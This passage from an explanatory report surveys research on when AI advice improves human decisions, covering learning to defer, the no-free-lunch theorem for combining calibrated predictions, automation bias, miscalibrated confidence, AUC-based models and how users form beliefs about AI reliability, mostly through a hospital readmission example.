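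The general condition, when the AI is better on average, is that the covariance between w and m − h must exceed the average of w times the gap between the two average losses. This means the person has to rely on their own judgement more where the AI is relatively weak, by enough to make up for being worse overall. The person and the AI need not be weak on different cases. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which both do worse on the first kind of patient than on the second. The person's losses are 1.48 and 0.02, the AI's are 0.53 and 0.47, and the loss with advice is again 0.45.

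Complementarity also means that some patients gain nothing from the advice. If advice lowered the doctor's loss on every kind of case, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every kind, which rules out complementarity. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that at least one group does worse than before. That is true if the doctor gives some weight to the algorithm on cases where it is weaker than she is. If she handles all of those cases herself, these patients do as well as before.

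### Why confidence figures alone are not enough

Measuring accuracy on every kind of case takes work, so a hospital might instead let whoever is more confident, the doctor or the AI, decide each case. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this is unsafe even if the doctor's confidence is as well calibrated as the AI's. The example of 100 patients below follows the construction in their proof.

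| Patients | Doctor's estimate of the chance of readmission | AI's estimate | Readmitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 83% | No |
| 2 | 20% | 100% | Yes |
| 40 | 100% | 83% | Yes |
| 8 | 83% | 20% | No |
| 2 | 100% | 20% | Yes |
| 40 | 83% | 100% | Yes |

Both sets of estimates are calibrated. For example, the doctor gives ten patients a 20% chance and two of them return, and she gives 48 patients an 83% chance and 40 of them return. If the doctor and the AI each predict readmission whenever their estimate is above 50%, each is right for 90 patients. But 16 patients have one estimate of 20% and one of 83%, and none of them return. Because 83% is further from 50% than 20% is, a rule that follows the more confident estimate predicts readmission for all 16, and it gets only 84 patients right overall. Averaging the two estimates gives just under 52% for these 16 patients, so it also wrongly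 predicts that they will all return.

The theorem applies to any deterministic rule that takes calibrated probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome from two or more agents and returns a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if, in every possible population, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. They call it *non-collaborative* if, whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, it gives the answer that one particular agent considers more likely. (If that agent's probability is exactly one half, the rule must always give the same answer.) The theorem states that every reliable rule is non-collaborative.

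The proof starts from a rule that does not always follow the same agent. For each agent, there is then some combination of probabilities at which the rule's answer differs from that agent's. Peng and colleagues build a small population in which the rule's answer there is wrong, and in which the rule is less accurate than that agent and no more accurate than any other agent. They do this for each agent and mix the populations, which makes the rule less accurate than every agent. The first three rows of the table are one such population and the last three are the other.

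This leaves three ways to collaborate. One is to follow the doctor except where the AI is certain, which is safe because a calibrated probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right. This gets 92 of the 100 patients right. Another is majority voting, which can work if the agents' judgements are known to be independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. The third is to record both estimates and the outcome for each patient. A hospital with these data would see that patients whose two estimates are 20% and 83% never return, and could get all 100 right.

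The theorem also applies only to accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If the measure is squared error, averaging the probabilities is never worse than the worst agent. It is an open question whether the result extends to questions with more than two answers. The theorem shows only that a bad population exists for each rule, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how often real hospitals resemble such a population.

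The simplest model can predict a benefit because it assumes that the doctor is right 90% of the time whatever confidence the AI displays. This assumption of uniform human error specifies how the doctor's accuracy relates to the AI's confidence, which calibration alone does not. The prediction of 92.5% accuracy depends on that relationship, not only on the doctor's overall accuracy.

### Learning to defer

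Machine-learning researchers have estimated human error case by case since 2017, for systems that decide some cases automatically and pass the rest to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, named this approach learning to defer. In the older method, rejection learning, a model incurs a fixed penalty each time it passes on a case, so it passes when its confidence is low. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the loss of the person who would decide instead. They proved that the two methods are equivalent if human error is uniform, meaning the person's loss is the same on every case. If the loss varies, the choice of method can matter a great deal. For example, a model that is poor at detecting an unusual form of melanoma should still decide those cases if the doctor is even worse at them.

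*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) states that, when only accuracy counts, the best possible rule is for the system to defer to the person when the AI's confidence is no higher than the person's chance of being right on that case. This is the acceptance threshold with k = 0 and a separate *a* for each case.

A single network learns to apply the rule, with "defer" as one more answer it can give. Each training example consists of a case, the true answer and the person's answer. If the person was wrong, training rewards only the true answer. If the person was right, it also rewards deferring. The network therefore learns where the person tends to fail and can concentrate on those cases.

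One of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments used small photographs and a simulated person, whose answers were drawn from labels that real people had given each picture. This person was right 95.2% of the time on average, but 91.0% of the time on cats and 97.8% on horses. An AI that is 94% confident about a picture should therefore answer itself if the picture seems to show a cat, and leave it to the person if it seems to show a horse. Mozannar and Sontag had the person's labels for only 5,000 pictures, so they trained a model to predict the person's mistakes on 50,000 others. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, with the AI deciding about half of the pictures. A rival method that estimated the AI's and the person's reliability separately reached 95.1%, slightly below the person alone.

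Collecting so many decisions from one person is a serious practical problem, and the work is wasted if that person leaves. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, use the AI's uncertainty to list the plausible answers, then pick the expert who is best at telling them apart, so they don't need to train a deferral model. This cut the number of labels needed from each expert by up to 91.3% while maintaining accuracy when data was scarce.

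Accuracy is limited even with perfect deferral, because either the person or the AI has to decide each case alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with a task in which the person sees one feature of each case and the AI sees the other. A system that always picked whichever of them was right would still fail on the cases that need both features.

### What deferral leaves out

In deferral, the person never sees the AI's answer to the cases she decides, so her unaided accuracy is the only information about her that the system needs. A doctor who receives advice sees the AI's answer and makes the choice herself, an arrangement that Mozannar and Sontag call the reverse of their setting. We can't tell from her unaided accuracy how often a wrong recommendation would lead her to abandon a right decision, or how often a right one would lead her to correct a mistake.

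Predicting that requires a second set of error rates, for people who have seen the advice. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate both sets. They write r₀(x) for the expected loss on case x without the advice and r₁(x) for the expected loss with it, so r₀(x) − r₁(x) is the benefit of showing it. One person cannot judge the same case afresh under both conditions, so the researchers collect decisions on each case from at least two people, one with the advice and one without. Their estimates therefore describe an average member of the group, and a particular doctor may differ.

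People's unaided error rate may change when they work with an AI. Most evaluations of deferral use decisions that people made with no AI present and assume they would decide the same way after the AI hands them a case. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people's accuracy on wildlife-conservation data depended significantly on whether they learned the AI's prediction and whether they learned that it had deferred.

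*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians who treated simulated patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of three causes, and the AI gave a prediction for each cause. In the main analysis, where nearly all the predictions were wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Hiding the predictions and telling clinicians that the model was deferring recovered part of the loss.

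But the clinicians then left significantly more patients who needed treatment untreated than they had without AI. They seem to have taken the AI's silence to mean that nothing was wrong, although each had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice. A forecast based on their unaided decisions would not have predicted the effect.

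### Differences between people

The accept-or-solve model predicts that less accurate people gain more from advice. With the running example's AI and payoffs, a doctor who is right for 90% of patients of every kind gains 0.36 in utility. One who is right for 80% accepts every recommendation and gains 0.52. If this held in practice, a hospital could give the AI to its least accurate doctors first.

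An experiment with 140 radiologists found no reliable pattern of this sort. The radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions for 15 conditions, and gave each condition a probability from 0 to 100. Averaged over all conditions, the AI's effect on a radiologist's error ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Their unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. When they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

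Some of this spread is chance, but after a statistical correction for it, the half of the radiologists who gained more still improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.36. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and unaided error all failed to predict who would gain. Unaided error did predict error with the AI, so the radiologists who were more accurate without the AI tended to be more accurate with it too.

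A radiologist's unaided error and the benefit they get from AI need to be measured on separate patients to avoid an artefact of regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some unaided readings will probably do better on the next ones, with or without AI. When the analysts measured error and benefit on the same patients, the weaker radiologists appeared to gain far more from the AI, and the relationship was highly significant. It lost its significance when they used separate patients. The same artefact could explain other findings that AI helps weaker people most, unless those studies took this precaution.

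The size of the AI's own error better predicted whether its advice helped. Predictions within 20 points of the truth reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points, while those more than 80 points off increased it by 16.8 points. A radiologist in the accept-or-solve model would be equally exposed to the AI's mistakes when they accept its advice. But the model cannot explain why people of similar skill respond so differently, because it describes each person only by their accuracy and the effort it takes them to solve a case.

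### False alarms and misses

Accuracy also treats two kinds of mistake as the same. A doctor can miss a patient who returns to hospital after being left out of the support programme, or raise a false alarm by enrolling one who would have stayed well without it.

If the AI recommends "no readmission" at 75% confidence for 100 patients, 25 of them will return. Two doctors would each be right about 90 of these patients. The first misses ten of the 25 and raises no false alarms. The second catches all 25 but raises ten false alarms. In the running example, either kind of mistake lowers the payoff by 2 units, from a gain of 1 to a loss of 1. Suppose instead that a miss lowers it by 3 and a false alarm by 1, with effort still subtracting 0.5 per patient.

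| | Misses | False alarms | Effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every recommendation | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| First doctor solves | 30 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Second doctor solves | 0 | 10 | 50 | 60 |

The first doctor should accept the advice and the second should solve the cases, although they are equally accurate. To predict this, a forecaster needs each doctor's miss rate and false-alarm rate for that kind of case. Giacchetta and colleagues build their estimates the same way, multiplying the probability of each possible true answer by the chance that the person gets it wrong and adding up the results. They do this because advice can change the two error rates by different amounts.

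The radiologists' results also varied with the direction of the AI's errors. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too low were associated with a 2.7-point reduction in the radiologists' error, and predictions that were 20 to 40 points too high were associated with a 2.9-point increase. These were the AI's real predictions on real patients, so the X-rays it scored too high may have differed in other ways from those it scored too low, and the direction of the error may not explain the whole difference.

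The effort needed to correct a mistake can also depend on its type. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) had 78 professional annotators mark faces in videos for software to blur. Removing a false box takes two clicks, however many frames it spans, while adding a missed face can take work on every frame it appears in.

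The researchers compared two AIs with similar scores on the usual combined measure of accuracy. One proposed boxes freely and the other proposed only those it was confident about. Annotators with the freer AI finished significantly sooner and found more of the faces. The model could not have predicted this because it uses a single value, *k*, for effort, and checking a proposal took much less effort than starting from scratch.

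### Estimating the accuracies from little data

Each extra distinction between kinds of case, people or mistakes leaves fewer decisions to estimate each figure from. In the running example, a doctor should solve the 55% cases if she is right on more than 80% of them. The second doctor's true figure is 75%. If the hospital has 20 of her past decisions on such cases, there is a better than one-in-five chance that at least 17 were right, in which case the hospital will wrongly tell her to keep solving them. To reduce the standard error to 2.5 percentage points, it would need about 300 of these decisions, and she would have to see about 1,500 patients because only a fifth are of this kind.

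A mistake here lowers average utility by only 0.02. The loss would be larger if the mistake affected more patients. It would also be larger if her accuracy were further from the threshold, but then a small sample would usually be enough to detect the mistake.

The data also becomes harder to collect once the doctor starts using the AI. She still solves the 55% cases herself, so the hospital keeps learning about those. When she accepts a recommendation, the hospital no longer sees what she would have decided, so its estimates become outdated. Some outcomes are also ambiguous, because a patient who joined the programme and did not return might have stayed well without it.

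Giacchetta and colleagues derive an upper bound on the damage such errors can do when a system uses estimated benefits to choose when to show advice. The system's error rate can exceed that of the best possible policy by at most √(B* + B̂) × ε, where B* and B̂ are the shares of cases in which the best policy and the system show advice, and ε is the root-mean-square error of the estimates. If both show advice in half of the cases and ε is ten percentage points, the system's error rate could be up to ten points higher than the best policy's. The system could even do worse than never showing advice. The true loss is often much smaller, because an estimation error matters only if it changes whether the system shows advice.

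Decisions made with advice are usually scarcer than unaided ones, so Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, use unaided decisions to help estimate how often an expert errs with advice. They first estimate the expert's error rate without advice, using unaided answers that they can observe on every record. They then estimate the error rate with advice separately for the records the unaided expert got right and those the expert got wrong. If these two rates are 10% and 60%, respectively, and the unaided expert errs 20% of the time, the overall error rate with advice is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. The method needs the same expert's answer to a case with and without the advice, which is easy to get from a computer program but harder to get from a doctor, because she can't forget a recommendation she has read.

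A cautious doctor might settle for a rule that is sure to help even though she doesn't know exactly how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a rule exists. Their only baseline is the person without advice, so their "complementarity" is, in this report's terms, a guaranteed benefit of advice.

In their basic model the truth is a number, and the person and the AI each have a noisy estimate of it. The person knows how her own estimates relate to the truth and to the AI's. She doesn't know how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth, because that takes outcome data, which is expensive. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth that she considers possible, and γ the highest covariance between the AI's errors and her own. If she measures performance by squared error, she can add some fixed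 multiple of the AI's estimate to her own and be sure of a benefit exactly when

γ < δ × (the share of the variance in her own estimates that is noise).

This is because the AI's estimate helps only if it is related to what her estimate leaves out. The right-hand side measures how much of that the AI's estimate is sure to capture, and γ measures how far shared errors could cancel it. If δ is 0.5 and noise makes up 40% of the variance in her estimates, the guarantee holds as long as γ is below 0.2. If noise makes up only 10%, the limit drops to 0.05. So the less noisy her estimates are, the less error she can share with the AI before the guarantee disappears. If the AI's errors tend to be opposite to hers, γ is negative and any positive δ is enough. A person who knew the AI's quality exactly would not need this condition and could benefit from any new information in its estimates.

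Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models, which newer systems have since replaced. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. Prompting the AI to take a contrarian view lowered these figures to 0.50 and −0.34, the only negative correlation that any prompt produced. Correcting the human forecasts for their own past errors, with no AI involved, reduced the mean squared error from 0.514 to 0.154 on the event questions and from 0.0104 to 0.0052 on the survey experiments. Adding the AI's forecasts by a cautious rule, even with the contrarian prompt, reduced it further only to 0.153 and 0.0049.

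## Find out what the person knows about the AI

A doctor who knows her own accuracy on every kind of case can still use advice badly if she is wrong about the AI's accuracy. The doctor in the earlier example is right for 90% of patients of every kind, with β = 1 and an AI that displays 95% confidence for 50 patients, 75% for 30 and 55% for 20.

When she accepts the AI's answers for a group of cases instead of solving them, her average utility on those cases changes by (1 + β)(q − t). Here q is how often the AI is really right in that group and t is her acceptance threshold. If the group makes up a share s of all cases, then

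benefit of advice = (1 + β) × Σ s(q − t),

where the sum covers only the groups she accepts. Her beliefs determine which groups those are, but the AI's true reliability determines how much each one adds. With k = 0.5 the threshold is 0.65, and a doctor with a perfect mental model gains 2 × (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10) = 0.36. The table compares her with two doctors who know less.

| What she believes | Accepts, k = 0.5 | Utility, k = 0.5 | Accepts, k = 0 | Utility, k = 0 |
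|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true reliability at each level | 95% and 75% cases | 0.66 | 95% cases | 0.85 |
| Only that the AI averages 81% | Everything | 0.62 | Nothing | 0.80 |
| Every displayed figure is 15 points too high | 95% cases | 0.60 | Nothing | 0.80 |
| (No advice) | | 0.30 | | 0.80 |

With k = 0.5, she can get 0.32 of the possible 0.36 by knowing only the average. With k = 0, knowing the average gains her nothing, because the AI is less accurate than she is overall and she can't tell its good cases from its bad ones.

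When k is 0.5, the doctor who distrusts the figures solves the 75% cases herself. This lowers her utility but raises her accuracy, so a trial that measured only accuracy would count her mistake as an improvement.

Small errors in the person's beliefs about the AI often don't change her decision. With k = 0.5, she could underrate the 95% recommendations by almost 30 points and still accept them, but underrating the 75% ones by more than 10 points would change her decision. So a forecaster needs to find out which side of the threshold her beliefs fall on, which is easier than measuring them exactly.

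Advice harms her when she accepts the AI's answer on cases where its true reliability is well below the threshold. Suppose k is 0 and the AI is right on only 80% of the cases where it displays 95%. If she believes the display, her benefit is 2 × 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.90) = −0.10. Her utility falls from 0.80 unaided to 0.70, and her accuracy from 90% to 85%. With k = 0.5, accepting is still the right choice despite the same overconfidence, because 80% is above the threshold of 65%. Her utility is then 0.51, below the 0.66 she expected but well above the 0.30 she would get alone.

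### How people learn when an AI errs

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues watched people form these beliefs in an online game. Workers had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. The software generated the rule for the right answers at random, so nobody could become good at the task. A worker who accepted a recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. If q is the probability that the recommendation is right, accepting earns more on average than computing only when 4q − 16(1 − q) is positive, which means q must be above 80%.

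Workers could earn money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and nothing else. One worker learned from an expensive mistake to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning to override those too, the worker made another mistake on a small red circle, and only then worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of this worker's mistakes came before round 45.

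Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers varied the rule behind Marvin's errors:

- Workers earned less when the rule had two parts ("red squares and small circles") than when it had one ("red squares").
- They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.
- For a given number of features, they earned more when the rule named more of them. Such a rule covers fewer objects, so the errors are more specific.

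The researchers also made the rule unreliable. In two conditions, Marvin erred on either 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and on none of the others. Workers still improved over time in both, but in the 70% condition, fewer than half of them trusted Marvin in many of the rounds where it was right. In another condition, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of workers who chose the best action stayed close to 50%.

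The payoffs may explain part of that failure. When Marvin is always right outside the rule, accepting its recommendation there earns 4 cents. When Marvin is right 85% of the time there, accepting earns only 1 cent on average, and an occasional loss of 16 cents makes even that gain hard to notice. The workers therefore had little to gain from learning the rule and poorer evidence to learn it from. Real doctors are usually in the same position, because few AIs have a large class of patients for whom they are always right.

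The results probably overstate people's ability to learn. To remove spam, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, some of whom may have been honest but never found the rule.

### When an update breaks what people have learned

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used the same game to study the effect of updating the AI. Players worked with Marvin for 150 rounds, and halfway through, the researchers raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. One group got a compatible update, which only removed errors. If Marvin had erred on blue squares, for example, it now erred only on small blue squares. Another group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. Players scored higher after the compatible update. After the incompatible one, they scored lower than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%,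 because they had to learn a new rule for when Marvin erred.

The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose k is 0 and the doctor has learned from experience that the AI does well on 50 of her patients, so she accepts its advice for them whatever confidence it displays. An update lowers its accuracy on those patients from 95% to 80%, but raises it from 75% to 95% on the next 30 and from 55% to 75% on the last 20. The AI's overall accuracy rises from 81% to 83.5%, but her benefit from advice falls from +0.05 to −0.10 because she still accepts its advice only for the 50 patients on whom it has become less accurate.

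To see how often ordinary retraining causes such changes, Bansal and colleagues compared six pairs of classifiers, each with an old one trained on 200 examples and a replacement trained on 5,000. They defined a compatibility score as the share of cases the old classifier got right that the new one also gets right. The score was 0.40 for a simple classifier that predicts deaths in hospital and between 0.53 and 0.76 for the other five pairs.

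The 0.40 is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. If the old classifier was right on 70% of cases and the new one failed on 60% of those, the new one could be right on at most 58%, which would be strange for a better classifier. The paper also states that the score is 0 when all the errors are new. That doesn't follow from the formula, but it would be true of the share of the new classifier's errors that the old one also made. If the figures measure that share, 60% of the new classifier's errors were unfamiliar to users, which is still a serious problem.

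The proposed remedy adds a penalty during training for errors on cases the old classifier got right. Developers can choose how much weight to give it. On the three datasets, increasing compatibility somewhat reduced performance only a little, but getting close to full compatibility could reduce it much more.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

A doctor who goes by the displayed confidence doesn't have to learn a new rule after each update, as long as the figures remain accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of inaccurate figures. They asked 126 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, a task people get right about 65% of the time on their own. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another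 and 80% for the last. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice, without receiving any feedback.

| Average confidence displayed | Gain in accuracy from the advice | Participants who judged the AI's calibration correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (accurate) | 11.9 points | (not compared here) |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 26% |

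Most people who worked with a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was about right. They followed the underconfident AI too rarely and the overconfident one too often, and either mistake reduced the benefit by around 40%.

The advice still helped in every group, whereas the overconfident AI in the running example did harm. That AI is right 80% of the time and the doctor 90%, so she becomes less accurate whenever she follows it. The participants were slightly less accurate than their AI on average, so following it too often did less damage.

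### Confidence that sorts right answers from wrong ones

A doctor who knows that an AI is overconfident can correct for it, but she can't correct for poor discrimination, where the AI's confidence barely differs between its right and wrong answers. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, build a model around discrimination, which they call metacognitive sensitivity.

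The model uses ideas from signal detection theory, which describes how to make decisions from noisy evidence. θ is the AI's overall accuracy. The model converts each confidence figure c to log-odds, logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)), and assumes that on this scale the figures for right answers follow one bell curve and those for wrong answers follow another of the same width. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d. A more intuitive measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence contains no information about which answers are right.

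Let x be the number of standard deviations by which a figure exceeds the average for right answers. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the answer is right are

logit(θ) + dx + d²/2.

With no effort cost, a person whose accuracy is a on every case should accept when this is at least logit(a), that is, when x is at least

r = (logit(a) − logit(θ))/d − d/2.

She then solves a share Φ(r) of the cases the AI gets right and a share Φ(r + d) of those it gets wrong. Her accuracy with advice is therefore

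θ[1 − Φ(r)] + a[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)].

The part before the plus sign counts the right answers she accepts, and the rest counts the cases she solves correctly herself. The formula contains only a, θ and d. It leaves out calibration because the model assumes she knows how likely the AI is to be right at each confidence figure. Developers can often repair calibration by rescaling the figures after training, but this doesn't change the AUC because the figures stay in the same order.

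The AI in the running example has an accuracy of 81% and an AUC of about 0.77. For the doctor with a = 0.9, the formula gives 91.5%, close to the 92.5% calculated earlier from the AI's three separate confidence levels. With an AI that is right only 75% of the time but has an AUC of 0.90, she would reach 93.2%. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion, because the less accurate AI is the better adviser. An inversion can't happen if the person is only guessing, because she should then accept all of the AI's advice, and the most accurate AI is best for her.

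In a test of the model, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and named the most common of four colours. Each person did 100 trials with one of five AIs. They answered first, then saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could change their answer before learning the right one. Alone, they were right 55% of the time on average. The table compares their results with what the formula gives for a = 0.55.

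| AI's accuracy | AUC | Accuracy with advice, by the formula | Accuracy with advice, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The 55% AI was a significantly better adviser than the 66% AIs with AUCs of 0.89 or less. This strongly supports the model, and the formula is never more than about four points off. People fell furthest below the formula's prediction where the AI's confidence was most useful. They also had an advantage that the formula ignores, since they could follow their own answer when they felt sure of it. They therefore probably used the AI's confidence less well than the table suggests.

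An AUC of 0.99 is unusually high, and few developers will face such a stark choice. When Li and Steyvers examined 102 versions of older open language models on a reading test, accuracy and AUC had a correlation of 0.84, so the more accurate model usually had the higher AUC too. A hospital choosing between two AIs of similar accuracy should still compare their AUCs, because AUC alone made a difference of up to 11 points in the experiment.

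### A rational user with one wrong belief

The doctor may also misunderstand what the AI's prediction is about. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in its training data received minimal treatment, heavy treatment might extend this patient's life. If they received the heaviest treatment available, it is better to spare this patient the suffering that heavy treatment causes. A doctor who is wrong about the training data could therefore make the wrong decision even when the prediction is accurate.

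In the model, a perfectly rational Bayesian doctor starts with some beliefs and updates them by the rules of probability. She uses the AI's prediction to revise her beliefs about past patients and about how well the treatment works, then chooses a treatment based on the revised beliefs. In the main simulation, she chooses either 10 or 20 units of a drug, and gives the higher dose if she expects it to add more than five months of life. Each unit actually adds one month, so 20 is the right choice. The AI has learned from 1,000 past patients to predict survival from body weight, without using the dose.

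A simplified example shows what can go wrong. In the simulation, a patient of average weight survives about 4 months, plus 1 month for each unit of the drug. Past patients of this weight received 12 units on average, so the AI predicts 4 + 12 × 1 = 16 months. The doctor sees this prediction and works backwards from it.

| She believes past patients received | Her belief about each unit, before | Dose without advice | What she infers from "16 months" | Dose with advice | Benefit of advice |
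|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 1 month | 20 | 12/12 = 1 month | 20 | 0 |
| 12 units | 0.2 months | 10 | 12/12 = 1 month | 20 | +10 months |
| 30 units | 1 month | 20 | 12/30 = 0.4 months | 10 | −10 months |

The doctor in the middle row had the wrong idea about the drug, and the prediction corrected it. The doctor in the bottom row was right about the drug and would have chosen well without the AI. But she overestimated the past doses, so 16 months looked disappointing to her, and she concluded that the drug hardly works.

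In the simulations too, wrong beliefs about the treatment effect tend to be corrected, while wrong beliefs about past treatment can make the outcome worse than with no advice at all. When the AI has the wrong mathematical form, a moderately wrong belief about the patients' characteristics can also do harm.

The doctor in the bottom row needs to be told what treatment the past patients had. Better calibration wouldn't help her, because the AI is already accurate about patients treated in the old way, and better reasoning wouldn't help either, because she made no error in her inference. A readmission forecast has the same ambiguity if some of the patients in its training data had joined the support programme. A low predicted risk might mean that a patient is healthy, or that the programme works well for people like them.

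Nyberg and colleagues did not test real users. People who update less than a Bayesian would also be misled less by a wrong belief of this kind. The example requires a large mistake, since the doctor has to believe that past doses were more than twice their actual size. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that hospitals ask doctors for their beliefs before introducing an AI, simulate the decisions that follow, and correct any belief that leads to harm.

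### How beliefs change with use

Experience corrects wrong beliefs about an AI slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people did three tasks with what looked like a single AI assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. On each of a task's ten trials, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

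The researchers compared these estimates with a Bayesian rule. Someone who begins a task as sure of their belief as if they had already seen n₀ cases should, after the t-th new case, move their estimate by

(f − m)/(n₀ + t),

where m is the rule's estimate before that case and f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. To find n₀, the researchers asked people in advance how far a right or a wrong answer would change their minds. The participants then moved about half as far as the rule prescribed. In other words, they changed their minds less than they had themselves predicted.

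For the doctor with no effort cost and an AI that displays 95% but is right 80% of the time, this delay is expensive. Suppose she believes the 95% as firmly as if she had seen 20 cases. A Bayesian's estimate would fall to the threshold of 90% after about 10 more cases. If she moves half as far each time, it takes about 40, and each extra case on which she accepts the advice costs her 0.2 units on average. She may also wait weeks to find out whether each patient has returned to hospital. (The experiment lasted only ten trials per task, so people may speed up or slow down later.)

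Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one about 3 points higher. A user who doesn't know how an assistant's abilities are related can reasonably take good performance on one task as weak evidence about another. Biswas and colleagues therefore seem too strict in calling this carryover irrational on the grounds that a rational user should start afresh with an unrelated task. Because of the carryover, a forecaster can't assume that a doctor who has used a chatbot for letters has no expectations about its diagnostic advice. People who generally trusted automation also started with higher estimates, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point scale.

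These beliefs strongly predicted whether people let the AI answer. Among people with the same belief about the AI, those who were more confident in themselves let it answer less often, which is the direction the threshold rule predicts.

Some errors probably change beliefs more than others. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people lowered their estimate of an AI's accuracy more after it erred on an easy task than on a hard one. This gives some support to Amin, Yin and Khanna's assumption that an AI loses influence over difficult cases when it errs on easy ones.

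### Telling people what the AI is good at

Since learning from experience is slow, a hospital might tell its doctors how reliable the AI is. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of telling people how reliable an AI is. Its 272 participants judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right on 80% of the 40 profiles, and participants learned the right answer after each one.

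| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after being told that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the 80% average and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. The accept-or-solve model predicts roughly this result, since someone who is right 78% of the time and knows only the AI's average accuracy can reach at most 80%, by accepting all its answers.

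To get the figures for "similar people", the researchers trained a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of questions, to predict the main AI's mistakes. They then showed how often the AI was right for people in the same branch. This is practical when an AI has no useful confidence estimates of its own, although the tree was only 66% accurate at distinguishing the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones.

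Case-level figures can also mislead. The researchers chose the profiles so that half of the AI's errors came with high confidence. On those profiles, people who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction.

General warnings about the AI seem to work less well. Li and colleagues repeated their city experiment with another 126 people, but told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during practice on ten photographs. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, but their gain from advice did not improve significantly. It was 7.0 points with the underconfident AI and 8.0 with the overconfident one. Participants had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, and they rejected too much good advice from the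 overconfident AI.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. It gave the example of an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. A participant who took 20 points off an average confidence of 80% would estimate the AI's accuracy at 60%, below their own 65%, and would have good reason to ignore it. The wording can't explain the results for the underconfident AI, because the equivalent example there should have made people trust the AI too much, and they still followed it too rarely.

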